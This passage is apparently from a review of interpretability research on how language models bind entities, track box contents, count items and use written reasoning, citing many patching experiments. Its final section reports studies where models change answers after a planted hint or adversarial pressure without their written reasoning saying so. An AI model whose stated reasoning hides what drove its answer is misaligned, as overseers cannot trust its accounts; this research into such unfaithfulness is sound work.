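| People and containers, with the drinks' states free to change | The same | Mostly stays "coffee" | – |

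In the first row, each drink's state comes from the same word in the donor, so the change must come from the order information stored with it. The other two rows test whether the address and the pointer have a common source. If the drinks' states can change, the address and the pointer change together and still match. If the drinks' states are held fixed, only the pointer changes, and it leads to the wrong drink.

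### When one patched token is not enough

Patching one place at a time can miss a mechanism that uses two matching copies. Prakash and colleagues also used stories with sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which give Bob a belief about her cup. To switch the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, they patched in states from a story in which the observer could see the other person.

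Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together worked from layer 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues explain the gap by noting that each patch alone changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. Almost all of the effect in these layers comes from the interaction between the two patches, as in the earlier AND example. It is less certain what this lookup fetches, although attention knockout suggests it is the order number of the person observed.

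The same experiments on whole states gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of the 15 models tested, only these two and Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded 80 per cent accuracy both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 35 per cent without them and 9 per cent with them. The patching used only stories that the models answered correctly, so it explains how they succeed but not why they make errors.

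In partial tests on BigToM, a set of more varied stories, the pointer and the value of the last lookup appeared in similar layers, but along different directions in the state. A direction that holds the pointer in one kind of text may therefore be useless for finding it in another.

Two people and two drinks are also an easy case for order numbers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Position-based addresses worked well for items at the beginning and end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented them with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word an item is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. In a list of twenty boxes, a patched pointer might therefore transfer the order, the letter and the fruit to different degrees.

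### Addresses in abstract patterns

A model can also compute an address from a pattern. In "sun tree sun, lamp door", the next word should be "lamp", because the first example repeats its first word. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied such sequences in Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random words. The rule was either ABA, which repeats the first word, or ABB, which repeats the second. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

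Two kinds of donor separate the abstract variable ("the first word") from the word itself. Here they are with one complete example each:

| Condition | Recipient | Donor | If the variable moves | If the word moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | sun tree sun, lamp door → lamp | tree sun sun, door lamp → lamp | door | lamp |
| Token | sun tree sun, lamp door → lamp | sun tree sun, door lamp → door | lamp | door |

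In the abstract condition, both texts have the same answer but follow different rules, so only a change in the variable can produce "door". In the token condition, both texts follow the same rule, and only a change in the word can produce "door".

Patching individual heads revealed three groups:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. They attend to the earlier copy of this word and record its place in the pattern.
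- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, act at the last token. They read these records and predict which variable comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also act at the last token, where they fetch the word that the variable stands for in the unfinished example.

The first two groups responded in the abstract condition and the third in the token condition. As in the drinks stories, the last token holds an address before it holds the value. Removing the top-ranked heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas removing low-ranked heads from the same layers did so only when almost all heads were gone. The outputs of the first two groups were more similar when the underlying words were the same, so they retain some information about the words and the variables are not fully abstract.

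### Where the abstract variables come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on similar patterns. To test for an abstract variable, they took the average state at the third word under each rule and added the difference to that word's state in new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. It depended strongly on how varied the training data were:

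| What they varied | Least varied data | Most varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens that occur in only one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With 200 examples, the models failed even on new prompts of the kind they were trained on. The last row is more informative because all of its models solved such prompts. When every token kept the same role, a model could succeed by learning which tokens were As and which were Bs, without representing the rule. With a vocabulary of 100, a model trained this way failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

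These small transformers developed abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the last token apparently held both words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, and later layers rotated the right one into the subspace that determines the output. A model that works this way chooses between words already held at the last token, so it needs no address to fetch the right one. The study therefore helps explain how the first stage arises in large models, but not how the lookup stages do.

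A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, both on this task and on one with pairs of names and attributes, even though it can't match queries with keys. A successful swap of labels shows that the model uses something like a label, but more tests are needed to show that attention uses it to find the value.

### What happens when the contents change

The stored results discussed so far do not change, but Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which they do. In one example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the next sentence is an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. The model then has to say what is in Box R, and the correct answer is now the sock.

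The states at "rabbit" and "sock" cannot register the swap, because it comes later in the text. A stored result can therefore never be updated in place. The model could write a new list of contents at the swap sentence and read the answer from there. Or it could leave the old list as it is and redirect the lookup when the question comes. If the boxes have the labels 0, 1 and 2, the second option amounts to exchanging two labels:

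0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 2

A question about Box R starts with label 0, changes it to 1, and fetches the object that carried label 1 from the beginning.

Oh and Demberg argue for redirection. In Gemma2-9B, patching showed that information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the last token in the later layers, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. Patching at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect than patching at the full stop after the swap. It also worked for questions about all three boxes, whereas patching at the full stop affected only one.

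The difference in strength is weak evidence by itself, because the colon is the last position and a patch there in the top layers transfers the finished answer however the model computed it. The limited effect at the full stop is stronger evidence, since patching in a complete new list should have changed the answers for every box involved. But the model might spread such a list over several tokens of the swap sentence, in which case patching one of them would not transfer the whole list. The direct route from "sock" to the last token is evidence against this, because a model that read from a new list would have passed the object through the swap sentence.

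Path patching then identified 38 of the model's 672 attention heads as important for the task. With all other heads replaced by their averages, the model still chose the right object in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. For one group of these heads, copying only the attention weights from a text in which the answer was the first object raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. Attention weights contain no words, so this group must help determine where the model reads.

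To find out whether they do this by matching labels, Oh and Demberg shifted the label in the heads' queries, in their keys, or in both. If matching is the mechanism, either shift alone should redirect attention, and the two together should cancel out. The table gives the share of cases in which the most-attended label changed as intended:

| Shift | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
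|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Query | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Query and keys | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

Only Gemma2-9B shows the full pattern. In the Llama models, shifting the keys redirected attention, but shifting the query did not, and shifting both did not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the label mainly in the keys. Alternatively, the queries may contain the label in a form that a difference between averages can't capture. The evidence for redirection at the time of the question is therefore broader than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

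Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* for texts with several operations that put, remove or move objects. The models they studied gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of keeping a running record of the contents. This would also explain why Zhang and Lu could not transfer the number of objects between two changes. If the model never computes that number before the question, no earlier state contains it.

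Models do store some results early, such as the sentiment at a comma or the order numbers at a drink. But these experiments are evidence against the idea that a model revises such a result with each new sentence, so that the latest version is always stored somewhere in the text. Oh and Demberg's main experiments had three boxes and a single swap, and the pattern held when they added boxes and an irrelevant second swap. A long story with many dependent changes would be a harder test, because a model has a limited number of layers to work through them after the question.

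Leaving the work until the end can also cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box, models mark it with a tag that suppresses it in every box. If someone takes an apple out of box A while another apple remains in box B, the tag would presumably suppress both. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly corrected the problem by cancelling the tag.

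## How are partial results combined in a counting task?

A count depends on every item in the text, so a model has to combine many pieces of information, whereas a question about one box only requires it to fetch one stored fruit. The model could keep a running count that goes up with each item and use the last value, or it could leave the items separate and gather information from each at the end. Researchers have found signs of both methods, depending on how the items are laid out and whether the model writes down its steps.

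### A running count within one list

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CountScope, a tool for reading the number held in a single state. The tool is a short prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are. A researcher copies a state from another text into the placeholder and sees which number the model gives. Converting states directly into word scores, as other researchers do for names, gave unreliable results for numbers.

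In lists that repeat one word, CountScope recovered the position of almost every item from Qwen2.5-7B. The average probability of the right number was 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. In lists of different fruits, it was 0.57 for the fifth item and 0.07 for the seventh. Yet the model always gave the right total for such mixed lists, so it must have used information that CountScope could not read from single items.

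The answer depends heavily on the last item. Setting its state to zero lowered the probability of the right total by 0.95 on average. This fits a running count, but a real counter should also continue from whatever number it finds. To test this, the researchers copied the last k item states of a donor list over the first k items of a recipient list, which should give:

predicted answer = items in the donor + items in the recipient − k

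Suppose the donor has five apples, the recipient has four, and k is 2. The recipient's first two apples now carry the numbers 4 and 5. If the model continues from there, it numbers the other two 6 and 7 and answers 7, which is wrong for both lists.

The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* gives the average probability of the predicted answer. When the question came before the list, this probability in Qwen2.5-7B was 0 for one copied item, 0.82 for two and 1.00 for three. Copying two items without the comma between them gave 0.58, and copying only the comma gave 0.23, so the running count is spread over both items and commas. When the question came after the list, copying items and commas together never raised the probability above 0.23. The evidence for a counter is therefore much stronger when the question comes first.

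The model doesn't necessarily use the last value either. In another experiment, the researchers mixed states from two lists and predicted that the model would answer with the largest count it found. Suppose they replace the states of the last two items in an eight-item list with states from a three-item list. The last item's state then holds a count of 3, but the sixth item's state still holds a count of 6, so the predicted answer is 6.

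With two replaced items, the average probability of the predicted answer was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Llama3-8B. But the last item has the largest count in 49 of the 64 combinations of list lengths, so a model that used only the last item's count would score about 0.77 if all combinations had equal weight. Qwen's result exceeds this and supports the largest-count rule, while Llama's doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

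### Lists divided into parts

A running count becomes less reliable as it grows. The researchers found that small numbers become distinguishable in low layers and larger ones only in higher layers, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out. In their 2026 study, Hasani and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by dividing lists into parts of six to nine items with bars and having the model write down a count for each part. They compared four prompts, which gave Qwen2.5-7B the following accuracy:

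| List | Written steps | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | No | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Undivided | Yes | 45% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Divided | No | 20% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| Divided | Yes | 95% | 61% | 38% | 24% |

Neither the bars nor the written steps help much by themselves. The same holds for Llama3-8B and Gemma3-27B on lists of 31 to 40 items. Llama3-8B got 38 per cent right with both and 3 per cent with the best alternative, while Gemma3-27B got 55 and 40 per cent. GPT-4o, tested with larger parts, got 86 per cent of lists with 91 to 100 items right with both, and at most 26 per cent with any other prompt.

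Dividing a list with bars, without written steps, can make a model less accurate. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 80 to 8 per cent on lists of 11 to 20 items. The running count restarts after each bar, so no single item's count gives the total, and a model that answers with the largest count would give the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6 per cent of Llama3-8B's errors matched that size, but only 13 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's did, even though Qwen2.5-7B followed the largest-count rule more closely in the patching experiment. The rule therefore accounts for fewer than half of the errors in either model.

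Some models can combine the parts without writing out the steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained for mathematics, correctly counted 75 per cent of divided lists with 41 to 50 items without written steps, but only 52 per cent with them. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly counted 79 per cent of lists with 91 to 100 items without written steps, although it is a reasoning model and may have worked through the parts before its visible answer. So most of these models fail to add the parts without written steps, but this isn't a limit of transformers in general.

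When the models write partial counts, they add them more accurately than they count. Qwen2.5-7B's final sum matched its written counts in 86 per cent of cases, but the partial counts were right in only 53 per cent. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 96 and 48 per cent.

### From the list to the written count

Hasani and colleagues then traced the successful prompt through Qwen2.5-7B, using CountScope to locate the partial counts. These are stored mainly at the last item or comma of each part. In later parts, the last item became less reliable and the bar more reliable, while the comma remained reliable. The last comma comes before the last apple, so for its state to yield the full count, either the model must already have counted the apple that follows or CountScope must add one.

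To check whether the model uses these states, the researchers let it process the whole list and then set the states at the last comma and item of a part to zero in all layers. The probability of the correct written count for that part dropped sharply. Any information already copied from the items to the bar was left intact, so that information was not enough to preserve the count. Part of the drop may be due to general damage from the zeros.

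They also tested these states one layer at a time, either by setting them to zero in a single layer or by setting them to zero in every layer and restoring one layer from the clean run. Layer 22 of 28 had the strongest influence.

Attention knockout narrowed this down to individual heads. Blocking head 13 in layer 22 damaged the partial counts most. This head also attended most strongly to the last items of the parts while the model was writing those counts. Head 1 in the same layer was the most important for the final total. The model therefore seems to use different heads to bring a count from the list into its response and to collect the written counts for the sum.

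Many other heads attended to the same tokens, but blocking any one of them had little effect. Hasani and colleagues suggest that parallel routes can partly replace a blocked one.

### Swapping one partial count

The most direct test of the final addition takes two finished sets of partial counts and exchanges the states for one part between them, in layers 18 to 24. The experiment used lists with four parts of three to nine items each, but the published example has three:

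| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A before the swap | 7 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Response B before the swap | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Response A after the swap | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Response B after the swap | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Neither response originally had a total of 21 or 12, so the swap can't have transferred a finished total. The model must have combined the 6 from response B with the 7 and the 8 that stayed in response A. Hasani and colleagues report that the average log probabilities shifted from the old totals to the new ones, but not how often the new total became the model's answer.

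How much this reveals about hidden storage depends on which tokens were included in the swap. The paper lists the colon, the space and "the partition number". In "part 2: 4", the partition number would be the 2, which only labels the part. The swap came after the model had written this line, so the printed 4 presumably did not change, though the paper does not say so explicitly. If neither the digit nor its state changed, the model used a hidden 6 in place of the printed 4, which would be a striking result.

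If "the partition number" means the written count instead, the swap included the state at the digit. A state at a printed 6 will naturally encode a 6, so the experiment would mainly show that the model adds up the numbers it has written. This reading is hard to dismiss because, just before the total, the model attends strongly to the written numbers and only weakly to the original list.

In both cases, the partial counts remain separate until the last step. The swap doesn't reveal how the model then adds them.

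### Counting scattered records without reasoning text

In a list of apples, commas and bars mark the items to count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes these markers by scattering records through long essays. Each record gives a city's audit score, such as 86 for Seoul, and the model has to say how many records there are. The paper tests twelve models or pairs of related models, with and without reasoning text.

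In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy without reasoning text was 100 per cent for three records, 30 per cent for ten and 0 per cent for twenty. Reasoning text raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Shan and colleagues describe the two ways of counting with different formulas:

accuracy without reasoning text = 2Φ(1 / (2Nσ)) − 1

accuracy with reasoning text ≈ (1 − γ)^N

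N is the number of records, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the formula for direct answers, the model makes a noisy estimate and rounds it to the nearest whole number. The noise is σ for one record and grows in proportion to N. In the other formula, the model lists the records one by one and misses each with probability γ.

If σ is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, for example, one formula gives 90 per cent for three records and 20 per cent for twenty, while the other gives 97 and 82 per cent. The formulas describe the pattern of final answers reasonably well, but Shan and colleagues did not measure γ as an actual failure to find a record.

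To see where the difference arises, they studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. They propose that direct answers involve three stages: the records' states form in the low layers, attention heads in the middle layers collect information from them, and the last position combines it into a total.

For the low layers, they replaced all records with ordinary text of the same length and then restored the original states at those positions. They scored the change in the model's expected count, E, which is the average of the numbers 1 to 10 weighted by their probabilities:

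restoration = (|E_corrupted − N| − |E_restored − N|) / N

For example, if there are eight records and the patch raises the expected count from 2 to 6, the restoration is (6 − 2)/8, or 50 per cent. After layer 1, the patch gave a restoration of 47 to 50 per cent. A large effect is expected from any patch this close to the input. The effect fell below 5 per cent after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma.

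Restoring only the last token of each record had almost no effect. If the records carried a running count, that token would be the natural place to store it, just as the last item would be in a list of apples. The model seems to use information from the whole record, and the experiment is no evidence that this information includes a number. Each record could simply indicate that there is one more to count.

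To find the heads that collect this information, Shan and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays to the records from the last position, and how evenly:

score = M × exp(H) / N

M is the share of a head's attention that goes to records. H is the entropy of that attention's distribution across the records, and exp(H) is the number of records it effectively covers. With ten records, a head scores 0.6 if it spreads 60 per cent of its attention evenly over all of them, and 0.06 if it puts that 60 per cent on one record.

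Removing the 32 highest-scoring heads in Qwen changed the answer by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true count, compared with 4.0 per cent for random heads from the same layers. The effect was much smaller in Gemma, where removing the six highest-scoring heads changed the answer by 24.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for random heads.

Gemma's results are also hard to reconcile with the proposed order. Its highest-scoring heads are mainly in layers 30 to 36, but restoring the records has little effect after layer 18. The upper layers reuse keys and values from layers 23 and 24, so a patch after layer 20, for example, should still reach those heads. Either the heads depend on something besides the records' own states, or much of the information has already moved out of the records by then.

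For the last stage, Shan and colleagues copied the state at the answer position between prompts with different counts. When they copied it after the final layer, Qwen gave the donor prompt's count in 23 of 24 cases and Gemma in all 26. Any patch at that point has to work almost regardless of how the model counts.

A more informative experiment removed the part of the answer state that varies with the count. It started from runs with restored records and used the removal of an equally large part in another direction as a comparison. The error rose by 53.9 per cent of the true count in Qwen and 52.0 per cent in Gemma. Removing a similar part from the output of the collecting heads raised it by only 12.6 and 9.8 per cent. This second removal had an even smaller effect when the count was already missing from the answer state. Such a negative interaction would be expected if the heads' output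 passes through the answer state, because disrupting an early step matters less when a later one is already disrupted.

The answer state also helps explain why the models fail on large counts. The average states for neighbouring counts between 8 and 10 were only about 6 per cent as far apart as those between 1 and 3 in Qwen, and 11 per cent in Gemma. The variation between prompts with the same count changed far less, so the states for large counts overlap more. This supports the idea of a noisy estimate but does not establish that the noise itself grows, as the formula assumes.

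### With reasoning text: a counter or a bookmark?

When the model writes out its reasoning, it lists the records one after another, so it no longer has to gather them all at once. Before each item, certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. In one example from Qwen, about 90 per cent of a head's attention to records went to the correct one at each of three successive steps.

Shan and colleagues removed 128 of these heads in Qwen and six in Gemma, starting just before the last item and continuing until the end of the response. The table shows the increase in failures, in percentage points, over ten cases per model:

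| | Qwen3-8B: chosen heads | Qwen3-8B: random heads | Gemma-4-E4B: chosen heads | Gemma-4-E4B: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next record wrong or missing | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Final count wrong or missing | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The results for the next record are better evidence than the final counts, because removing heads affected everything the model wrote afterwards, and removing even random heads caused many wrong final counts. The number of heads that must be removed to make the model miss the next record differs greatly between models. With one head removed, Gemma got the next record right in only one case out of ten. Qwen still found it in at least nine cases out of ten with 64 heads removed.

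A model that lists records needs to keep track of its place. To find out whether it uses a counter, Shan and colleagues copied the states of one listed item over those of the item before it. They used unnumbered lists so that the model couldn't read its progress from the text. Suppose the model has listed five records, and the sixth item's states replace the fifth's. If these states track the model's progress, it should skip the sixth record and list the seventh.

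The patch made Qwen skip a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. The control, which patched the items with their own states, caused a skip in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials. After a skip, Qwen went on to the right next record in all 24 cases and Gemma in 20 of 21. Copying states in the other direction made Qwen repeat the record it had just listed in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30. Gemma usually continued correctly after the repeat, but Qwen did so in only 5 of 29 cases.

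The patched states therefore affect which record comes next. But they cover the whole item, including the city and its score, and patching only the last token or the last four tokens worked less well. A model could find the seventh record by locating the sixth city in the passage and taking the record after it, without keeping track of how many records came before. The patch may therefore have changed the model's position in the passage rather than a count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, noting that the states carry both the count and the content of the record.

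The final total doesn't show whether the model uses a counter or a bookmark, because the experiment's score covers only the order of the cities and all the Qwen continuations reached their 96-token limit. A better donor would come from a passage with different cities, so that its sixth item carries the number 6 and a city absent from the recipient's passage. A counter should still lead to the recipient's seventh record, while a bookmark for the city would have no matching record.

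Another experiment tested where the total comes from once the list is complete. Shan and colleagues kept the text in place but set the states to zero either at the records in the passage or throughout the reasoning text. They repeated this with lists in which the models used bullet points without numbers. The table gives the share of correct totals:

| States set to zero | Qwen, reasoning text | Gemma, reasoning text | Qwen, bullet list | Gemma, bullet list |
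|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 70% | 100% | 79% |
| Records in the passage | 97% | 70% | 91% | 62% |
| Everything the model wrote before the total | 1% | 15% | 12% | 30% |

The true counts were spread evenly from 1 to 10, so always answering with the same number in that range would be right 10 per cent of the time. With natural reasoning text, both models rely almost entirely on what they have written. That text often includes item numbers, so a model could copy the last one. With bullet lists, which have no numbers, the passage still makes a difference, and Gemma gets 30 per cent right without its list. Some of that 30 per cent may come from the length of the list, because the token positions stayed the same.

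For an unnumbered list, either a running count held at the last bullet or a fresh count made at the end, over all the bullets, could explain these results. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it removed the whole list at once.

Written steps can also change what a model learns in training. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count three target letters among 256 shuffled characters. The one that listed each match before giving the total reached 95 per cent accuracy, while the one that answered directly reached 21 per cent. Heads that attend to one match at a time developed only in the model that listed matches, which suggests that ordinary training on written lists is enough to produce them. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

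### Counts that a model holds but does not use

Reasoning text might help the model count because it builds a count that the model otherwise lacks. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) calls this the construction hypothesis. Alternatively, the model may already have the right count but fail to use it when it answers directly.

Shan and colleagues' probes appear to favour this second explanation, but they recover a record's place in the sequence only approximately. Without reasoning text, a linear probe on the last token of each record predicted its place with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. The places in the test data have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so even an R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of about 0.7 records, which is too large to tell neighbouring numbers apart reliably. A classifier that had to name the exact place was right in only 46 per cent of cases in Qwen and 40 per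 cent in Gemma.

Shan and colleagues also tried to change the answer by moving the last record's state along a direction that predicts the count. They tested each model on ten three-record prompts that it had answered correctly. Gemma's answers never changed. When they moved Qwen's state towards a higher count, seven answers changed across two layers, but six of these fell from 3 to 2. Moving the state in random directions also lowered some answers.

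This was a small test, and the direction came from a separate probe trained on passages with ten records, so it may not work for passages with three. But the result fits the other experiments on direct answers. If the model gathers a sign of presence from every record, it doesn't need a running count at the last one. The probe could succeed simply because the running count tends to be higher later in the passage.

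Steering worked in the lists of repeated words, where the last item does matter. The CountScope study took the average difference between states a given number of items apart in lists of fruit and added it to states in lists of animals. This changed the count as predicted in 54 per cent of cases for a shift of one item and 81 per cent for a shift of four. A count that can be read from the model's states can therefore be part of the calculation in only some kinds of text.

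Failures of output are harder to establish. In the experiments with ten repeated apples described earlier, Venkatesh argues that a late MLP overwrites a correct count with a wrong one. Converting the states around that MLP into scores for numbers gives a less uniform picture:

| Model | Top number before the MLP | Top number after it | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 8 | 10 |
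| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The MLP replaces the right number only in Llama-3.2-3B. In the other two models, it replaces one wrong number with another, although 10 remains among the top five in Llama-3.2-1B. Hasani and colleagues found this way of decoding states unreliable for numbers, so the table is not firm evidence in either direction.

Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong answer when spaces separated the apples but the right one when commas did, so they can count ten apples, and something about the format with spaces causes the error. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 in both formats and may never have had a usable count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) argues that such errors do not all have the same cause, and these three models are a good example.

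Two papers make similar claims about other kinds of counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how Llama and Qwen models count letters in words. According to Venkatesh's summary, it finds that probes can read the correct count from early layers and that later layers suppress it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that count objects in images.

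To show that a model had the right count but failed to use it, a researcher would have to copy the supposed count from a failed run into a run that normally succeeds. If the later layers of the second run used it to produce the right number, the failed run must have contained a usable count. If they didn't, the probe may have detected only the input's length.

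## Do written reasoning steps carry the intermediate results?

The models that listed records before counting them took their totals almost entirely from the written list. Other written reasoning may affect the answer less, because a model could work out the answer internally and write an explanation alongside it. To test this, researchers treat the problem as the treatment, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) as the mediator, and the answer as the outcome.

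To measure the indirect effect, a researcher keeps the problem and swaps in the reasoning from another one. To measure the direct effect, they change the problem and keep the old reasoning. Suppose a model writes "The sum in brackets is 5" for (2+3)×4 and "The sum in brackets is 7" for (1+6)×2. The two problems and the two sentences give four runs, as in the earlier patching experiments. Here is what two imaginary models would answer:

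| Problem | Written sum | Model that uses the written sum | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2+3)×4 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| (2+3)×4 | 7 | 28 | 20 |
| (1+6)×2 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| (1+6)×2 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

We can use the answer itself as the score and the first row as the baseline. The model that uses the written sum then has an indirect effect of 28 − 20 = 8 and a direct effect of 10 − 20 = −10. The total effect is 14 − 20 = −6, so the interaction is −4. For the model that ignores the sentence, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is −6.

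Both models have a large direct effect, because even the model that relies on the written sum has to take the multiplier from the problem. A large direct effect is therefore not evidence that a model doesn't use its written reasoning. Only the indirect effect distinguishes the two models.

If the second sentence continued with "so the answer is 14", the first model might answer 14 in the second row instead of 28. It could reach 14 by following the reasoning or by copying the last number. To rule out copying, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) includes a test with the numbers removed from the reasoning. It also avoids text from outside the model, comparing short and long reasoning by sampling many responses to the same question and picking two that follow the same plan.

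### From added mistakes to mediation

Early tests changed only the written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the text short, added mistakes to it, or replaced it with filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the text. How often the answer stayed the same varied considerably between tasks and was not strongly correlated with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. Models depended on the text most in AQuA and LogiQA, two tests that involve logical reasoning, possibly because they did poorly on these tests without it.

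Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, estimated the direct and indirect effects. They used school mathematics and two other sets of questions, and had GPT-4 write the changed problems and the reasoning for them. For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, they supplied GPT-4's reasoning instead of the model's own. This measures whether a small model follows reasoning it is given, but the model may respond differently to its own reasoning.

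In a later test from *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a model grading a student's work first fills in a rubric of six to eight true-or-false entries. A fixed formula turns any rubric into a score, so the expected score after an edit is known exactly. The researchers flip some entries and check whether the model's score changes as the formula requires. A model that grades directly from the student's work could give a score that matches its original rubric, but its score would not follow the edited one.

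### Measurements on recent models

Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments that add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, many studies count its reasoning as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that at least 80 per cent of the switched answers were unfaithful by this standard in every condition.

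But the reasoning could carry the hint's influence without naming it, for example by listing only arguments for B. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many conditions, and in 60 per cent of cases in one condition. In a separate mediation analysis with the hint as the treatment, they found that reasoning that never mentions the hint can still carry part of its effect.

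Answers can also change while the reasoning stays correct. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put reasoning models under adversarial pressure and examined the first time a right answer turned wrong. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning was still correct at that point in 50.7 per cent of cases on one set of questions, 50.0 per cent on another, and 55.1 per cent on questions with short free-form answers. The pressure must have affected these answers without passing through the written conclusion. They found no such gap with the reasoning switched off.

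On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share was only 32 per cent. The answer to these problems is usually the last step of the calculation, so it is less likely to differ from the calculation. All these figures are shares of the answers that changed, so they do not measure how often the pressure changed an answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the opposite direction by inserting text into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. It collects 100 responses to each of 50 questions per model and condition, and concludes that the reasoning influences the output.

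A model can also benefit from text whose steps are wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with the reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid derivation, but they still solved 82 per cent of new problems of the kind they had trained on. They therefore cannot get correct intermediate results from their text. They may compute those results internally, but the experiment did not test this.

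*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) gives three conditions for showing that a model's answer depends on the content of its written reasoning. First, when a researcher changes one relevant step but keeps the amount of step-by-step computation fixed, the answer must change accordingly. Second, extra text of the same length without that content must not have the same effect. Third, the answer must not already be fixed in the model's internal states before the written steps reach it, which researchers can only check by examining those states.

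### States at the reasoning tokens

A token's state can contain information beyond the word shown. Patching the states directly preserves this information, but swapping the text loses it, because the model then computes new states from the new words and the old problem.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. In the donor run, the model reasoned step by step. In the recipient run, it got the same problem with an instruction to give only the final number. They copied one reasoning token's state over the state at the last position of the recipient's prompt, in the same layer, and let the model continue.

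Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 per cent of the problems in the direct format, compared with 84.6 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were 19.8 and 89.2 per cent. Mehrafarin and colleagues gave every reasoning token one of twelve labels and measured how often a patch from each kind led to the right answer:

| Label | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
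|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "eats" | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Entity | "Janet" | 36.1% | 39.6% |
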